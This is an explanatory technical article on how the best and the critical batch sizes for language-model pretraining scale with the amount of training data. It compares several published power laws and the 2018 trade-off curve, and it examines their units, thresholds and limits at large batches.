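# How the best batch size for training language models grows with dataset size, and whether the fitted laws hold at large batches

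## Batch size, training data and the two quantities in dispute

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, through many small updates. The batch size is the amount of text processed before each update. Since 2018, several research groups have measured how the best batch size depends on the amount of training data. Most find that it grows as a power of the amount of data, but they report different exponents. One group argues that the formulas are based on batches too small to establish anything about large ones.

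In this literature, N is the model size in parameters. D is the dataset size, the total number of tokens a training run processes, normally once each. B is the batch size in tokens, and S is the number of steps, or updates, so S = D/B. A run over 100 billion tokens takes 200,000 steps with a batch of half a million tokens and 12,500 steps with a batch of eight million.

### Gradients, steps and noise

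The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2.56 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 8%. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how long the step is.

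Most of the studies discussed here use AdamW, the standard rule for updating a language model's weights during training. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so that parameters with small gradients still move. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. Each step replaces the weights w with (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u, where u is the rescaled gradient, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient. With η = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, both ordinary values, weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in 5,000 per step.

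The learning rate usually changes during a run, following a plan called the learning-rate schedule. *Predictable Scale* (Houyi Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) raised it linearly over the first 2,000 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (Bingrui Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used both constant schedules and a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises over the first billion tokens, stays level for most of training and falls to zero over the last five billion. These settings interact with the batch size. A learning rate that suits a small batch may be wrong for a large one, so a fair comparison of two batch sizes requires tuning the learning rate separately for each.

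Computing the true gradient would require processing all available text at every step, so the optimizer instead uses the average gradient over a random sample, called the batch. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explain in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that the batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, and that its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the typical error, but the same data then yield only a quarter as many steps.

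Whether increasing the batch size is worthwhile depends on how large it already is. When the batch is very small, each update is mostly noise. Many such updates together still move the model in the right direction because their errors average out, but applying their sum in one step would work almost as well. A larger batch therefore saves steps and needs almost no extra data. When the batch is very large, two random batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the work per step for a barely better update. McCandlish and colleagues put the transition between these cases roughly where the noise in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself, and they call the batch size at that point the gradient noise scale.

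Researchers report batch sizes in either sequences or tokens. A sequence is the stretch of text that the model reads as one piece, and the number of tokens in a batch is the number of sequences times the sequence length. For example, 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens make 524,288 tokens, or about 0.5 million, and 8,192 such sequences make about 8.4 million, which Bingrui Li and colleagues round to 8 million. Sequence length varies between studies, so comparing batches by their number of sequences can mislead. A batch of 252 sequences of 2,048 tokens holds 516,096 tokens, almost as many as a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

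### The lowest-loss batch and the largest useful batch

There are two different things that "the right batch size" can mean, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest final loss for a fixed model size N and a fixed amount of data D. Houyi Li and colleagues define it jointly with the learning rate, as the pair of values that gives the lowest loss when the architecture, the kind of text, N and D are held constant. They trained 120 models from scratch to map the loss for a single case, a model of one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The loss rose on both sides of the best pair but changed fairly little close to it.

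The critical batch size is the point beyond which adding parallel computation, in the form of larger batches, saves few training steps. To find it, researchers fix a target loss instead of a data budget and count the steps each batch size needs to reach it. Shallue, Lee and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), found the same pattern in every problem they tried. At first, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so the data needed stay the same. Then the savings shrink, and eventually a larger batch saves nothing. Because this change is gradual, the critical batch size depends on a chosen threshold. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, put it where the run needs 20% more steps, and therefore 20% more data, than perfect halving would give. McCandlish and colleagues put it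 where the run needs 100% more data than the minimum, a point on the hyperbola they fitted to data against steps.

The optimal and critical batch sizes differ in whether they take the number of training steps into account. The optimal batch size minimizes data use regardless of the number of steps, while the critical batch size allows a limited amount of extra data to shorten the run. The difference does not come from fixing the data in one case and the loss in the other. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the constant batch size that reaches a given loss with the least data also gives the lowest loss from that amount of data.

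A batch can therefore be larger than the optimal size but still below the critical size. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 610 million parameters on 12.1 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The final loss was 2.563 with 252 sequences per batch and 2.592 with 1,008, so the larger batch is above the optimum. However, it took about 5,900 steps instead of 23,400. Their fitted formula for the critical batch size, with the threshold at 100% extra data, gives roughly 2,100 sequences for this much data, more than twice the larger batch. Someone with plenty of text and limited time could reasonably prefer the batch of 1,008.

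This verdict depends on the threshold. On the hyperbola, a batch at 47% of the critical size needs about 47% more data than the minimum. If the limit were 20% extra data, the largest batch allowed would be around 430 sequences, and the batch of 1,008 would exceed it.

### Power laws and extrapolation

Because 120 trial runs of a full-scale model would be too expensive, researchers find the best batch size for many small runs, fit a formula and extend it to the large run. The formula is nearly always a power law, B = c·D^m, where B is the best batch size, D is the dataset size, c is a coefficient and m is an exponent. Doubling the data doubles the best batch size if m is 1, multiplies it by 1.41 if m is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if m is 0.

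Taking logarithms of both sides gives log B = log c + m·log D, a straight line with slope m, which is simple to fit. Houyi Li and colleagues tried batches that doubled from 32,768 tokens to 4,194,304, noted the best one for each combination of model size and dataset size, and fitted the line to the logarithms by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared errors. They repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamplings of their results and averaged the constants. The result was B = 0.58·D^0.571 tokens, which they named Step Law. Model size, N, does not appear in it because the best batch size hardly changed with N. Under this law, multiplying the amount of data by ten multiplies the best batch size by 3.7.

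Changing the unit of batch size changes a law's coefficient but not its exponent. Bergsma and colleagues' law gives the optimal batch as 0.0306·D^0.383 sequences. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, that is about 63·D^0.383 tokens. Comparing the coefficient 63 with the other law's 0.58 would be very misleading about how far apart the two laws are, because their exponents also differ.

The slope is hard to pin down, mostly because the loss changes so little near the best batch size. In a sweep over 10.4 billion tokens, with the learning rate tuned for each batch, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports best losses within 0.001 of each other for batches from 256,000 to one million tokens, and within 0.004 at two million. That is much flatter than the 610-million-parameter example above, where a fourfold change in the batch moved the loss by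 0.029, so the flatness evidently varies with the set-up. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, draws a rule of thumb from two large collections of runs that the batches wasting at most 5% of the computation span about a factor of four. Small random differences in training can then decide which batch in a sweep comes out best, and each point on the logarithmic plot may lie far from the true line.

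An error in the fitted exponent does little harm within the range of the data, since a batch size that misses the optimum by a factor of two performs only slightly worse. It matters more in extrapolation, because the error in the predicted batch size grows as a power of the increase in dataset size. If two laws agree at some dataset size and their exponents differ by 0.1, their predictions differ by a factor of 1.26 at ten times the data and by a factor of 2 at a thousand times the data.

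The exponents in the published laws differ by more than 0.1. For the example's 12.1 billion tokens, Step Law gives an optimal batch of about 0.33 million tokens and Bergsma and colleagues' law gives about 0.46 million, so the two agree for practical purposes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At that size Step Law gives the larger batch, 19 million tokens, which is nearly three times the 7 million from the other law.

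### What the studies disagree about

The dispute is about the exponent and about whether any of the fitted laws applies to large batches. Proposed exponents for the optimal batch size include 0.383 from Bergsma and colleagues, 0.571 from Houyi Li and colleagues, and 0.688, which Schaipp derived from a law that the Chinese company DeepSeek had stated in terms of computation. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) adds 0.46. Shuai, Wang and colleagues, in *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024), also found a power of D when they held the amount of data fixed. To test large batches, Bingrui Li and colleagues trained a model of 164 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, with batches of 0.5 million and 8 million tokens, and the larger batch never reached the lower loss. They suspect that the earlier laws failed this test because they were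 fitted at about two million tokens per batch or below, where every batch is still small by the noise-scale criterion. (Houyi Li and colleagues list batch sizes up to 4.2 million tokens, but Bingrui Li and colleagues put the largest batch in the fit itself at under two million.) If they are right, a law could have the correct exponent over the range where it was fitted and still be wrong at 8 million tokens.

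### Training time and hardware

Batch size matters in practice because training steps must run one after another, while the sequences within a batch can be processed at the same time. Many processors can each compute a gradient on a share of the batch, then pool the results. The batch size limits how many processors can usefully work at once, and the number of steps sets a minimum time for the run. Zhang and colleagues note that a single large training run can cost millions of dollars, and that communication delays between machines may increasingly limit such runs.

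A larger batch can shorten training but require more data. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model to nearly the same loss with 2,016 sequences per batch and 23 tokens of data per parameter as with 4,032 sequences and 30 tokens per parameter. The second run used 30% more data but took 35% fewer steps. With twice as many processors and the same time per step, it would finish in about two thirds of the first run's time.

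Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 million steps with a batch of 7 million tokens, and about 780,000 with a batch of 19 million. If 19 million is the true optimum, a team that uses 7 million trains for nearly three times as long, even though it has the processors to go faster, and ends with a slightly worse model. If 7 million is the optimum, a team that uses 19 million finishes sooner, but with a higher loss than it could have reached on the same data.

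## The critical batch size and how it grows with data

How much extra data a shorter run costs depends on how the batch compares with the critical batch size. Most measurements of that size rest on one formula, which McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. For runs that take the same model to the same target loss with different batch sizes, it puts the steps S and the data D on a hyperbola:

(S/S_min − 1)·(D/D_min − 1) = 1

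Here S_min is the number of steps that training would need with an enormous batch, and D_min is the amount of data that it would need with a very small batch. Runs can approach either minimum but never reach it.

### The trade-off curve

The hyperbola follows from a simple model of a single training step. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that a step along a noisy batch gradient, with the best possible step length, achieves only the fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the loss reduction from a step along the true gradient, where B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If B_noise stayed constant, a run with batch size B would need S = S_min·(1 + B_noise/B) steps. Multiplying by B gives the data, D = S_min·(B + B_noise), which cannot fall below D_min = S_min·B_noise. So S/S_min − 1 equals B_noise/B, D/D_min − 1 equals B/B_noise, and their product is 1. B_noise actually changes a good deal during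 a run, so McCandlish and colleagues average it over training and find S_min and D_min by fitting the curve to actual runs.

They define the critical batch size as B_crit = D_min/S_min. Multiplying out the hyperbola gives S·D − S·D_min − D·S_min = 0. Dividing by S, and using the fact that D/S is the batch size B, gives

D = D_min + B·S_min = D_min·(1 + B/B_crit).

The same derivation gives S = S_min·(1 + B_crit/B). A run at the critical batch size therefore needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps, which is where the threshold of 100% extra data comes from.

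For example, take a target loss with D_min = 10 billion tokens and S_min = 5,000 steps, so that B_crit is 2 million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Data needed (tokens) | Steps | Data above the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 million | 10.5 billion | 105,000 | 5% |
| 0.4 million | 12 billion | 30,000 | 20% |
| 2 million | 20 billion | 10,000 | 100% |
| 8 million | 50 billion | 6,250 | 400% |

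Increasing the batch size from 0.1 to 0.4 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 71% and requires 14% more data. The same fourfold increase from 2 to 8 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 38% and requires 2.5 times as much data.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, only one of which was language modeling. The others included image recognition, Atari games and the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude.

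### An early law based on the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first widely used rule for how the critical batch size of a language model grows. They made it a function of the loss L alone:

B_crit = 2·10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens

The exponent 1/0.21 is about 4.8, so the critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%. It is roughly 0.27 million tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. For the largest models they could train, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimated it at 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training. They plotted the law for two models.

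Under this law, model size and data affect the critical batch size only through the loss they produce. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to scale training as compute C grows, with batch size increasing as C^0.24 and dataset size D as C^0.27. Batch size therefore grows roughly as D^0.89, nearly in proportion to the data, while the number of steps hardly rises. Later studies found an exponent closer to 0.5, but the figures are not directly comparable because Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation puts most of the extra compute into larger models.

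### Separating model size from data

Larger models usually train on more data and reach a lower loss, so if the critical batch size depends on model size, data or loss, it appears to depend on all three. To separate the effect of model size from that of data, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 85 million, 151 million, 302 million, 604 million and 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 512 tokens. Their batch sizes ranged from 64 to 16,384 sequences, or about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens.

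If the learning rate falls during a run, the run's length must be set in advance, which makes it awkward to count the steps to a target loss. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out noise much as a falling learning rate does. In their tests, this performed about as well as a cosine schedule, particularly at large batches. They used Adam without weight decay because they found that weight decay hardly changed the critical batch size. They tuned most settings on the 151-million-parameter model and reused them elsewhere, but tuned the averaging rate and one of Adam's internal constants for every model and batch size.

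For each model, the target was the validation loss that a batch of 256 sequences reached after about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most compute-efficient ratio. They then counted the steps S that every other batch size B needed to reach this loss and fitted S = a + b/B, which is the trade-off curve with a as S_min and b as D_min in sequences. Their critical batch size is the one that needs 20% more data than the batch of 256 to reach the target loss, which is b/(5a) + 1.2·256 sequences. For the 302-million-parameter model, a is 2,095 steps and b is 11.4 million sequences, so the critical batch size is 1,087 + 307 = 1,394 sequences, or 0.71 million tokens.

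They made three comparisons:

- **Model and data together.** At about 20 tokens per parameter, the critical batch size rose from 745 sequences for the smallest model to 2,533 for the largest. The fit was 93.2·N^0.47 sequences, with N in millions of parameters.
- **Data fixed.** With 3.07 billion tokens for every model, the curves nearly coincided. The fit was 621·N^0.087, so a model eight times as large had a critical batch size only 20% larger.
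- **Model fixed.** They trained the 302-million-parameter model to five targets, corresponding to between 1.7 and 24.6 billion tokens. The critical batch size rose about as much as in the first comparison.

The third comparison used the same amounts of data as the first, so each run of the 302-million-parameter model could be compared with a run of a different-sized model trained on the same number of tokens. The curves for each pair largely overlapped. In separate tests on the smaller models, the curves were similar for sequences of 512 to 4,096 tokens, and it made no difference whether a model was made wider or deeper.

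Zhang and colleagues concluded that data drives the growth, and they restated their law as B = 22.91·D^0.47. The formula roughly matches the forecasts published with it, such as a critical batch size of 2,833 sequences for 30 billion tokens, only if D is in millions of tokens and B is in sequences of 512 tokens. The forecast table's caption, however, has D in billions. With both quantities in tokens, the law is about 17.8·D^0.47. The constants almost certainly come from the five models of the first comparison, because putting N = D/20 into that comparison's 93.2·N^0.47 gives 22.8·D^0.47. Bergsma and colleagues instead took the formula to give a batch size in tokens and to be fitted to the 302-million-parameter runs.

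The mix-up can affect real training runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses 22.91·D^0.47 as the critical batch size in tokens, for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, and subtracts 20% for safety. If D is also in tokens, the formula gives 29% more than it should, which uses up the whole safety margin. The procedure then rounds down to a power of two, which usually restores some of the margin.

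The exponent of 0.47 is based on five models and five amounts of data spanning a factor of 14. The evidence that model size has little effect on the critical batch size at fixed data comes mainly from one amount of data, and the evidence that the critical batch size grows with data at a fixed model size comes from one model.

### Measuring the critical batch size with a falling learning rate

Bergsma and colleagues wanted the same quantity for runs with a falling learning rate, which is standard practice. In their own runs it fell to zero. A single run of this kind gives a meaningful loss only at its end. They therefore worked out the data needed for a target loss from many complete runs:

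1. For one model size and one batch size, train separate models on several amounts of data, and fit the curve L(D) = E + c·D^(−β) to their final losses.
2. Repeat this for each of the other batch sizes, so that every batch size has its own curve.
3. Choose a target loss. Read off each curve the data D that the batch size needs to reach it, and divide by B to get the number of steps.
4. Fit the trade-off curve to these pairs of D and S, and take B_crit = D_min/S_min.
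5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other target losses, and the whole procedure for other model sizes, then fit a power law to the pairs of D_min and B_crit.

The fitted law was B_crit = 0.0471·D_min^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 96·D_min^0.462 tokens. D_min is the theoretical minimum number of tokens needed to reach the target loss, and actual runs use more. A run at the critical batch size uses twice D_min, because the threshold was set at 100% extra data. The critical batch size is about 4 million tokens when D_min is 10 billion, and it grows by a factor of 2.9 for every tenfold increase in D_min.

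This study is larger than Zhang and colleagues'. It trained about 400 models, with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on the SlimPajama text collection, mostly using 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. There is less evidence for the largest models, though. Bergsma and colleagues advise using at least three amounts of data to fit each loss curve and trusting the curves only between measured points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, their list of main runs includes more than one batch size at only two amounts of data.

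For the 3.3-billion-parameter model they had just the two runs mentioned earlier, with batches of 2,016 and 4,032 sequences at 23 and 30 tokens per parameter. The final losses, 2.1688 and 2.1695, were close enough to treat as equal. If the trade-off curve holds, the ratio of the two amounts of data, r = 30/23, gives the critical batch size:

B_crit = (4,032 − 2,016·r)/(r − 1) ≈ 4,610 sequences

The fitted law predicts about 4,250 for the corresponding D_min, which agrees well with the estimate, but the estimate is sensitive to r. If equal losses had required a ratio of 1.25 instead of 1.30, the estimate would have been about 6,050, and with a ratio of 1.35 it would have been about 3,740.

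The exponent also rises when the fit includes the larger runs. The published value of 0.462 comes from the small-scale runs only. When Bergsma and colleagues refitted the law to random subsets of all their points, the middle 80% of the exponents lay between 0.491 and 0.526. They attribute part of the difference to the 111-million-parameter model, whose critical batch size fell below the trend as the data grew. When scaling a prediction from 10 billion to 15 trillion tokens, using an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.462 would make the predicted batch about 1.4 times as large.

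In an older experiment with LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, its developers trained the language model BERT on 85 billion tokens and saw no speedup when they doubled the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. This independent result fits the critical batch size of about 12 million tokens that Bergsma and colleagues calculate for that much data. But BERT learned to fill in missing words and used a different training recipe, so a match this close is partly luck.

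### The factor of five between the two definitions

Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one that requires 20% extra data, while Bergsma and colleagues use 100%, so their numbers need converting before they can be compared. The trade-off curve is D/D_min = 1 + B/B_crit. At 20% extra data, D/D_min = 1.2 and B/B_crit = 0.2, so the critical batch size at 100% extra data is five times the batch size at 20%.

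Bergsma and colleagues therefore multiplied the 22.91 by 5 and divided by 2,048 to convert to sequences of their own length. This gave 0.0559·D^0.47, compared with their own 0.0471·D^0.462. They took the nearly equal exponents as a sign that two very different studies had measured the same fundamental relationship. Correcting the units lowers the converted coefficient from 0.0559 to 0.0433 and reduces the difference between the two laws at 10 billion tokens from 43% to 11%.

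The factor of five, however, assumes that the 20% is measured from D_min, while Zhang and colleagues measured it from the data needed at a batch size of 256 sequences. According to their fitted curves, that batch size already needs 12% more data than D_min for the smallest model, but only 2% more for the largest. No conversion is necessary, because they published a and b for every model, and b/a is the critical batch size at 100% extra data.

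| Model size | D_min (tokens) | Batch at 20% extra data, from batch 256 | Batch at 100% extra data, same curve | 96·D_min^0.462 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 million | 1.5 billion | 0.38 million | 1.12 million | 1.65 million |
| 151 million | 2.9 billion | 0.49 million | 1.66 million | 2.27 million |
| 302 million | 5.8 billion | 0.71 million | 2.78 million | 3.13 million |
| 604 million | 10.0 billion | 0.97 million | 4.05 million | 4.01 million |
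| 1.2 billion | 22.2 billion | 1.30 million | 5.70 million | 5.81 million |

The actual ratio between the two thresholds in these data ranges from 2.9 to 4.4. For the two largest models, the critical batch size agrees with Bergsma and colleagues' law to within 2%, even though the studies used different text, sequence lengths and schedules. For the smallest model, the law gives a value 47% too high. A power law fitted to the five values at 100% extra data has an exponent of about 0.62, well above the law's 0.462.

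So the exponents match partly because of how the critical batch size happens to be defined. Counting from the batch of 256 adds a constant 307 sequences to every model's critical batch size. That raises the small values proportionally more than the large ones, which lowers the exponent from 0.62 to 0.47. The laws that Zhang and colleagues list for other thresholds are hard to reconcile with their fitted curves. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the law for 50% extra data gives about 2,600 sequences, while the curve gives about 5,950. The similar exponents of these laws, 0.48 at 10% extra data and 0.44 at 50%, therefore may not show that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

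The two studies agree fairly well on the critical batch size for datasets of about 6 to 22 billion tokens, but much less on how fast it grows. They differed in text, sequence length, weight decay, learning-rate schedule and tuning, and any of these could have changed the slope. One study has only five data points, so its slope could also be off by chance.

### Data, loss or computation

Researchers can determine whether data, computation or loss governs the critical batch size by comparing models of different sizes. They cannot separate the three by measuring a single model, because its data and computation rise together as it trains, while its loss falls.

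Computation is the easiest explanation to rule out for the growth of the critical batch size. It is roughly proportional to model size times dataset size (N·D), so multiplying either by eight multiplies computation by about eight. But in Zhang and colleagues' fits, eight times the data raises the critical batch size by a factor of about 2.7, while eight times the parameters at fixed data raises it by a factor of 1.2.

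Loss is a more serious candidate for the variable that governs the critical batch size. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data, so by Kaplan and colleagues' law its critical batch size should be larger. Schaipp quotes a loss formula from a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla models. After 3.07 billion tokens, it gives a loss of about 3.21 for a model with 151 million parameters and 2.86 for one with 1.2 billion. With those losses, Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts that the larger model's critical batch size is about 1.75 times the smaller one's, but the measured ratio is 1.2. The comparison is only approximate, because the loss formula was fitted to models trained on different text, but it counts against loss as the governing variable.

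Bergsma and colleagues tested the point more directly by plotting their critical batch sizes against the loss. The points fell on several roughly parallel lines, one for each model size or for each ratio of data to parameters. When they plotted the same batch sizes against D_min, a single power law fitted all the points fairly well, explaining 94% of the variation.

Their explanation also shows why the older law seemed to work. The loss is approximately a floor plus two terms, one falling as a power of N and the other as a power of D, with similar exponents (0.313 and 0.282 in their fit). If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, N is proportional to D, so the part of the loss above the floor is roughly a power of D. A critical batch size that grows with D will then also look like a power of the loss.

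Schaipp got similar results by fitting a formula to other researchers' runs. The formula has separate loss terms for model size, batch size and number of steps, and Schaipp used it to redraw Zhang and colleagues' three comparisons. The curves hardly moved with model size but moved a lot with data. The model size result is weaker evidence than it looks, because giving model size its own term largely assumes that it does not interact with batch size. The dependence on data is more informative.

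The evidence that the critical batch size depends on data, rather than on loss or computation, is therefore good but limited. With an exponent of 0.087 for model size, a thousandfold increase in parameters would still multiply the critical batch size by 1.8. Zhang and colleagues expect this effect to fade because, with suitable scaling of the initial weights and learning rates, very wide networks all train in nearly the same way. Extra width should therefore eventually stop changing the critical batch size, but their comparison at fixed data stopped at 1.2 billion parameters. They also prove, for a simplified regression problem, that the critical batch size can grow as a power of the amount of data. Both studies used each token only once, so they cannot separate the effect of more distinct text from that of longer training.

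### Where the trade-off curve fails

All of these critical batch sizes come from fitting the 2018 curve, which is wrong at small batches. In D = D_min·(1 + B/B_crit), the data needed rises with B even when B is small, so a batch of one would always need the least data.

In Bergsma and colleagues' runs of the 610-million-parameter model, with the weight decay tuned for each batch size, the final loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.565 with 126, and 2.563 with 252. The trade-off curve predicts the opposite order. At several model sizes, they saw the smallest batches move away from D_min, when the curve predicts they should approach it. They are unsure why, and suggest that other optimizer settings may need tuning for such small batches. The differences in loss are slight, so they probably have only a modest effect on a critical batch size estimated mainly from larger batches. Still,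 this reversal means that D_min is an extrapolation and that no batch size achieves it.

The failure is more obvious in the long constant phase of a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Zhou and colleagues trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, all with a constant learning rate of 0.0006 after warmup. The curves of loss against data for different batch sizes crossed. Small batches needed less data to reach a given loss at first, as the trade-off curve predicts, but larger batches needed less data to reach low losses.

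The cause lies in the assumption about step length. McCandlish and colleagues' derivation gives each batch size its best step, so a noisier gradient simply gets a shorter step and still makes progress. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis the step length ε is fixed. With a simplified loss surface that curves equally in every direction, the expected improvement per step is proportional to

ε − ½·ε²·(1 + B_noise/B).

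When ε is small, the loss keeps falling only if B is larger than about ½·ε·B_noise. Below that size, noise undoes all the progress. The noise scale grows during training, so the smallest workable batch grows too, and training with a fixed batch size that was efficient early on eventually stalls.

Zhou and colleagues present this as a failure of the critical batch size under the new schedule, unlike the older cosine schedule. However, their use of one learning rate for every batch size seems to matter more than the schedule. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the 2018 measurements also kept the rate constant during training. Zhang and colleagues did too, but averaged the weights, and they found that each doubling of the batch size nearly halved the number of steps, from 64 up to about 1,024 sequences. By Zhou and colleagues' own formula, halving the learning rate would halve the smallest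 workable batch, but they acknowledge that they did not test other rates.

### Two repairs

Both proposed corrections add a minimum batch size, below which no number of steps reaches the target loss. The data needed to reach that loss then rises both as the batch size shrinks toward the minimum and as it grows large, so an intermediate batch size needs the least data.

Zhou and colleagues replace the hyperbola with three joined pieces that give D as a function of S. Near S_min, where batches are very large, D falls in proportion to 1/(S − S_min). In the middle, it follows a parabola whose lowest point marks the optimal batch size. For very long runs, it rises along a straight line whose slope, in tokens per step, is the minimum batch size. The optimal and minimum batch sizes both grew as the target loss fell.

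The new curve follows the data closely, but it has six free constants, while the hyperbola has two. It starts with ten, and requiring its pieces to join smoothly removes four. Four of the five models had data for only eight batch sizes each. Zhou and colleagues also computed the points from smooth curves fitted to the loss rather than measuring them directly. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence that a minimum and an optimum exist than that the curve has this particular shape.

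The other repair keeps a single equation. It comes from von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, a study of models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. In Schaipp's statement of it, the curve is

([S/S_min]^α − 1)·([B/B_min]^α − 1) = 1,

where B_min is the minimum batch size and α is a fitted constant. The second factor now contains the batch size where the original had the data. Solving for S and multiplying by B shows that the data needed is lowest at B = 2^(1/α)·B_min. With α = 1, a minimum batch of 0.1 million tokens and S_min = 5,000 steps, a batch of 0.15 million needs 2.25 billion tokens, 0.2 million needs 2 billion, and 0.4 million needs 2.67 billion.

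This version has only three constants, which makes it easier to test. However, it comes from work on diffusion models, which may respond to batch size differently. Von Rütte and colleagues saw no sign of the optimal batch size levelling off in their experiments, although they expect that a critical batch size exists.

Either repair would also change the conversion between thresholds, because the factor of five comes from the original hyperbola. On the single-equation curve with α = 1, using 20% more data than the minimum allows a batch 1.7 times the size that needs the least data, and using 100% more allows one 3.4 times that size. The second batch is twice the first, so multiplying a 20% threshold by five would overstate the critical batch size by a factor of about 2.5.

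## Power laws for the batch size that gives the lowest loss

Most groups look for the lowest-loss batch size directly, by fitting a power law to the best batch sizes from many sweeps, rather than repairing the trade-off curve. This takes a lot of compute, which Zhou and colleagues think has severely limited research on the question. Houyi Li and colleagues used nearly a million GPU hours to fit their law.

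The groups also predicted the optimum from different variables. DeepSeek used compute, another group used model size, and three groups used dataset size alone. The most recent study, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* by Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, used both dataset size and model size.

### Laws in computation and model size

Researchers count the computation C of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. A common approximation is C = 6ND. In its 2024 report on the DeepSeek LLM models, the company fitted the optimal batch size and learning rate as powers of C. Bergsma and colleagues quote the batch law as

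B = 0.292·C^0.3271 tokens.

Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6·10^20 FLOPs, for which the law gives a batch size of 1.8 million tokens. Ten times the computation roughly doubles the batch size.

A law in C alone gives the same batch size for a small model trained on a lot of text as for a large model trained on little, if both use the same amount of compute. DeepSeek's researchers noticed, however, that the best settings varied slightly between such runs. Houyi Li and colleagues make the stronger objection that fixing the compute budget restricts which combinations of N and D the experiments can cover.

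Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, came to batch size through a different problem. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and the Chinchilla team at DeepMind had disagreed about how large a model to train with a given amount of computation, and Porian and colleagues wanted to know why. Their batch law was a by-product, as was the finding that small batches need one of Adam's internal constants retuned. At each model size they tried a range of batch sizes and learning rates, and obtained

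B = 0.7576·N^0.703 tokens.

Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the parameter count N was always D/20, where D is the number of training tokens. The results therefore support a law in dataset size equally well, and substituting D/20 for N gives a best batch size of 0.092·D^0.703. These experiments can't separate the effect of model size on the best batch size from the effect of dataset size.

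A third option is to predict the best batch size from the final loss, as the MiniCPM developers did. Houyi Li and colleagues point out that using such a law requires knowing the model's final loss before training it.

### Converting DeepSeek's law from computation to data

To compare DeepSeek's law with laws in D, Schaipp assumed that model and data grow along the compute-optimal path. This is the series of (N, D) pairs that reach the lowest loss for each amount of computation. DeepSeek found that D grows along it roughly as C^0.475. The conversion takes three steps:

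1. On the path, D = q·C^0.475 for some constant q, so C = (D/q)^(1/0.475), or about (D/q)^2.105.
2. Putting this into the batch law gives B = 0.292·(D/q)^(0.327·2.105) = 0.292·(D/q)^0.688.
3. With q at about 5.9, the coefficient 0.292/q^0.688 comes to 0.086.

The result is B = 0.086·D^0.688 tokens, which is remarkably close to the 0.092·D^0.703 from Porian and colleagues' experiments.

The conversion fails away from the path. Substituting C = 6ND into the original law gives B ≈ 0.52·N^0.327·D^0.327, so if model size is fixed, the exponent on D is 0.327, less than half of 0.688. On the path, N grows as about D^1.105, which adds the remaining 0.361, so more than half of the converted exponent comes from making the model larger.

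For real models, the converted law gives a much larger batch than DeepSeek's original law. With 10 trillion tokens, the original law gives a batch of about 16 million tokens for a model of 7 billion parameters and 33 million for one of 70 billion. The converted law gives 76 million for any model size. The original law reaches that figure only at around 900 billion parameters, the model size on DeepSeek's path for 10 trillion tokens. Developers often train much smaller models on that much text because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

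### Laws fitted to the amount of data

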